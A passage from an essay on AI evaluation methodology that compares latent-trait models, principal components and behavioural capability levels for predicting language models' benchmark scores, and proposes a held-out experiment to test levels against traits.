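Kearns also compared how well three methods predict scores on a task not used to estimate capabilities, holding out each of the 19 sets of questions in turn. The first method estimated hidden capabilities from the other 18 sets with the structured model. The second, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024 as "observational scaling laws", summarised the same 18 scores by principal components. The third used only model size. For each method, Kearns used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the held-out task to fit the relationship between the method's estimates and the scores on that task, then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

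The average squared error on the rescaled scores was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. So a model's results on other tasks predict its score on a given task much better than its size does.

The comparison between the first two methods bears more directly on hidden traits. A principal component is a weighted sum of observed scores, which summarises behaviour without assuming a hidden cause, whereas the structured model separates hidden capabilities from errors specific to each task. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the total gain came from a single task, on temporal sequences, which both methods predicted badly. The structured model also had information about size that the principal components lacked. The comparison therefore doesn't show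 that hidden traits improve prediction, though 19 tasks may be too few to detect a modest improvement. All 19 also come from one multiple-choice benchmark, so the results are weak evidence about prediction on a new kind of task.

### The objection from explanation and prediction

Someone who believes in hidden traits can accept all this and still object that behavioural levels are no use for science. Suppose a system solves a new chemistry problem and somebody asks why. The answer "because it is at level 3" means only that the system behaved like certain other systems on earlier tests. If that is all a level records, it seems to give no basis for predicting the result of the next test.

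The objection is right that a level describes a pattern without explaining it. But a trait estimated from the same results explains it hardly any better. Voudouris and colleagues make this point about the usual applications of item response theory to AI. In these, a task counts as difficult because systems fail it, and a system counts as able because it solves tasks that others fail, so explaining a failure by difficulty or low ability is circular.

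Better explanations come from theories about tasks. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from research on human memory. When people memorise items while dealing with distractors, theory predicts that recall will be harder if the distractors are the same items in a different order than if they are in the same order, and psychologists can trace the difference to particular mental processes. For language models, a tester could lengthen the numbers in an arithmetic problem while keeping the number of steps fixed, then add steps while keeping the numbers the same length. If only the extra steps caused errors, the tester would have learned something about why the system fails. This experiment needs carefully varied tasks, and a tester who uses behavioural levels can run it as easily as anyone else. ADeLe's graded demands are an attempt to supply such tasks on a large scale.

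The objection is weaker about prediction. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain why a score can predict success on new tasks with very little theory. It is enough that

- the test tasks are independent of the system, so that, for example, it hasn't trained on them;
- they are independent random draws from one fixed supply of tasks;
- there are enough of them.

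The success rate on the test is then a good estimate of the success rate on further tasks from the same supply. This reasoning doesn't involve a hidden trait, and it also supports levels based on success rates. Freiesleben and Zezulka also warn that any wider claim needs further assumptions. For example, success on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, doesn't by itself show progress in classifying images generally. This limit applies to trait models as much as to levels, because fitting a formula to old tasks doesn't make new tasks resemble them.

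The strongest argument for a hidden trait concerns tasks that nobody can safely set. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a system could design a dangerous virus. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to estimating a material's strength without breaking it. Engineers test the material under safe loads and extrapolate to higher ones. Similarly, a tester could measure how a system's performance falls as harmless tasks get harder, then extrapolate to dangerous ones. Grouping systems by how alike they behaved on past tests does not provide a trend to extrapolate from.

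That is a real advantage, but it comes from arranging tasks by measured demands, which a tester can do without assuming a hidden trait. The extrapolation also depends on the same features making both harmless and dangerous tasks hard, and Voudouris and colleagues call finding such features the primary scientific challenge. They give the example of measuring the heat of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, such as a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. If five respond, the tea has "a temperature of 62.5%". The number rises with heat, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be available. Ordinary scores have this weakness, and so do levels based on a haphazard collection of benchmarks.

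Propensities can also make predictions wrong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. Two systems at the same capability level may therefore perform differently on a new task because one is more cautious. The finding is evidence that hidden quantities can be useful for prediction. A behavioural tester can expand the stated tests to include tasks that reveal caution, but must first think to do so.

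### A test of levels against traits

A tester can find out by experiment whether members of a level stay alike on new tasks and whether a trait model would predict their results better.

1. Set aside three groups of tasks before forming any levels: a random sample of the same kinds as the rest, one whole kind of task, such as all of chemistry, and the hardest tasks of the remaining kinds.
2. Use the other tasks to form levels and to fit trait models, with one trait and with several.
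3. Check whether systems at the same level are still alike on each held-out group, at the original tolerance. Do the same for pairs from neighbouring levels.
4. Reveal some systems' results on the held-out tasks and predict the others'. For each task, the level's prediction is the success rate of its revealed members. The trait model's prediction comes from a success curve fitted to all the revealed systems.
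5. Include a method with neither levels nor traits, such as principal components or the average of the most similar systems.
6. Compare the methods by average squared error, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

Models that share a base model should be revealed or hidden together, because near copies split between the two groups would make any method look good. This could remove a lot of the data. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept only 591, largely because many were redundant.

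The comparison in step 3 has to allow for chance. Suppose two systems each have an 80% chance of passing each of 200 held-out tasks. Their scores will still differ by more than a tolerance of five percentage points about 19% of the time. So if 80% of same-level pairs stayed alike, the levels would have held up about as well as chance allows. If only 50% did, the systems would have been less alike than the original tests suggested. If pairs from neighbouring levels stayed alike just as often as same-level pairs, the boundary between those levels would be of little use for predicting which systems behave alike.

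In step 4, levels and trait models have different weaknesses. Suppose ten programmers each have a 90% chance on every programming task and a 10% chance on every chemistry task, and ten chemists have the reverse. A model with one trait gives all of them the same ability and predicts 50% on everything, for an average squared error of 0.25. Levels based on separate scores in the two subjects predict 90% and 10%, for an error of 0.09. Levels based on total scores would also have an error of 0.25, and a model with two traits would also reach 0.09.

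Now suppose that a single trait is the right description and one level contains systems with success rates from 70% to 90%. The level predicts about 80% for all of them. For a system at 90%, the expected error is 0.10, compared with 0.09 for a perfect trait model, so the rounding adds little error. If a level has only ten revealed members, chance variation in their success rate adds more, about 0.016. A trait model can use data from every revealed system at once, so it will probably predict better whenever levels have few members, even if the trait is only a convenient formula.

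For that reason, the comparison in step 5 is the fairest test of whether a trait is needed. If a method based only on observed similarities predicts as well as the trait model, the trait isn't needed for prediction. If the trait model is clearly better, especially on the held-out kind of task and on the hardest tasks, testers should use it to make predictions, even if regulators keep simple levels for their rules. The test has to use new tasks because a variable can fit every old result perfectly and still not help predict new ones. This is true of the artificial variable in Suppes and Zanotti's proof when every system has its own pattern of results.

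Even if the trait model predicted better, that would not show that the trait causes anything, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. To show causation, a realist would need experiments that change the supposed cause, such as further training that raises results on tasks the training didn't cover.

The tester can use the same data to check whether a level means the same thing for systems from different developers. Sühr and colleagues recommend a similar check for traits, called measurement invariance, which tests whether people with the same amount of a trait are equally likely to give any particular answer, whatever group they belong to. For levels, the tester can check whether knowing a system's developer improves the prediction when its level is already known. It may well help, because models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes. If it does, the tester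 should report results by developer within each level or add tasks that separate the groups.
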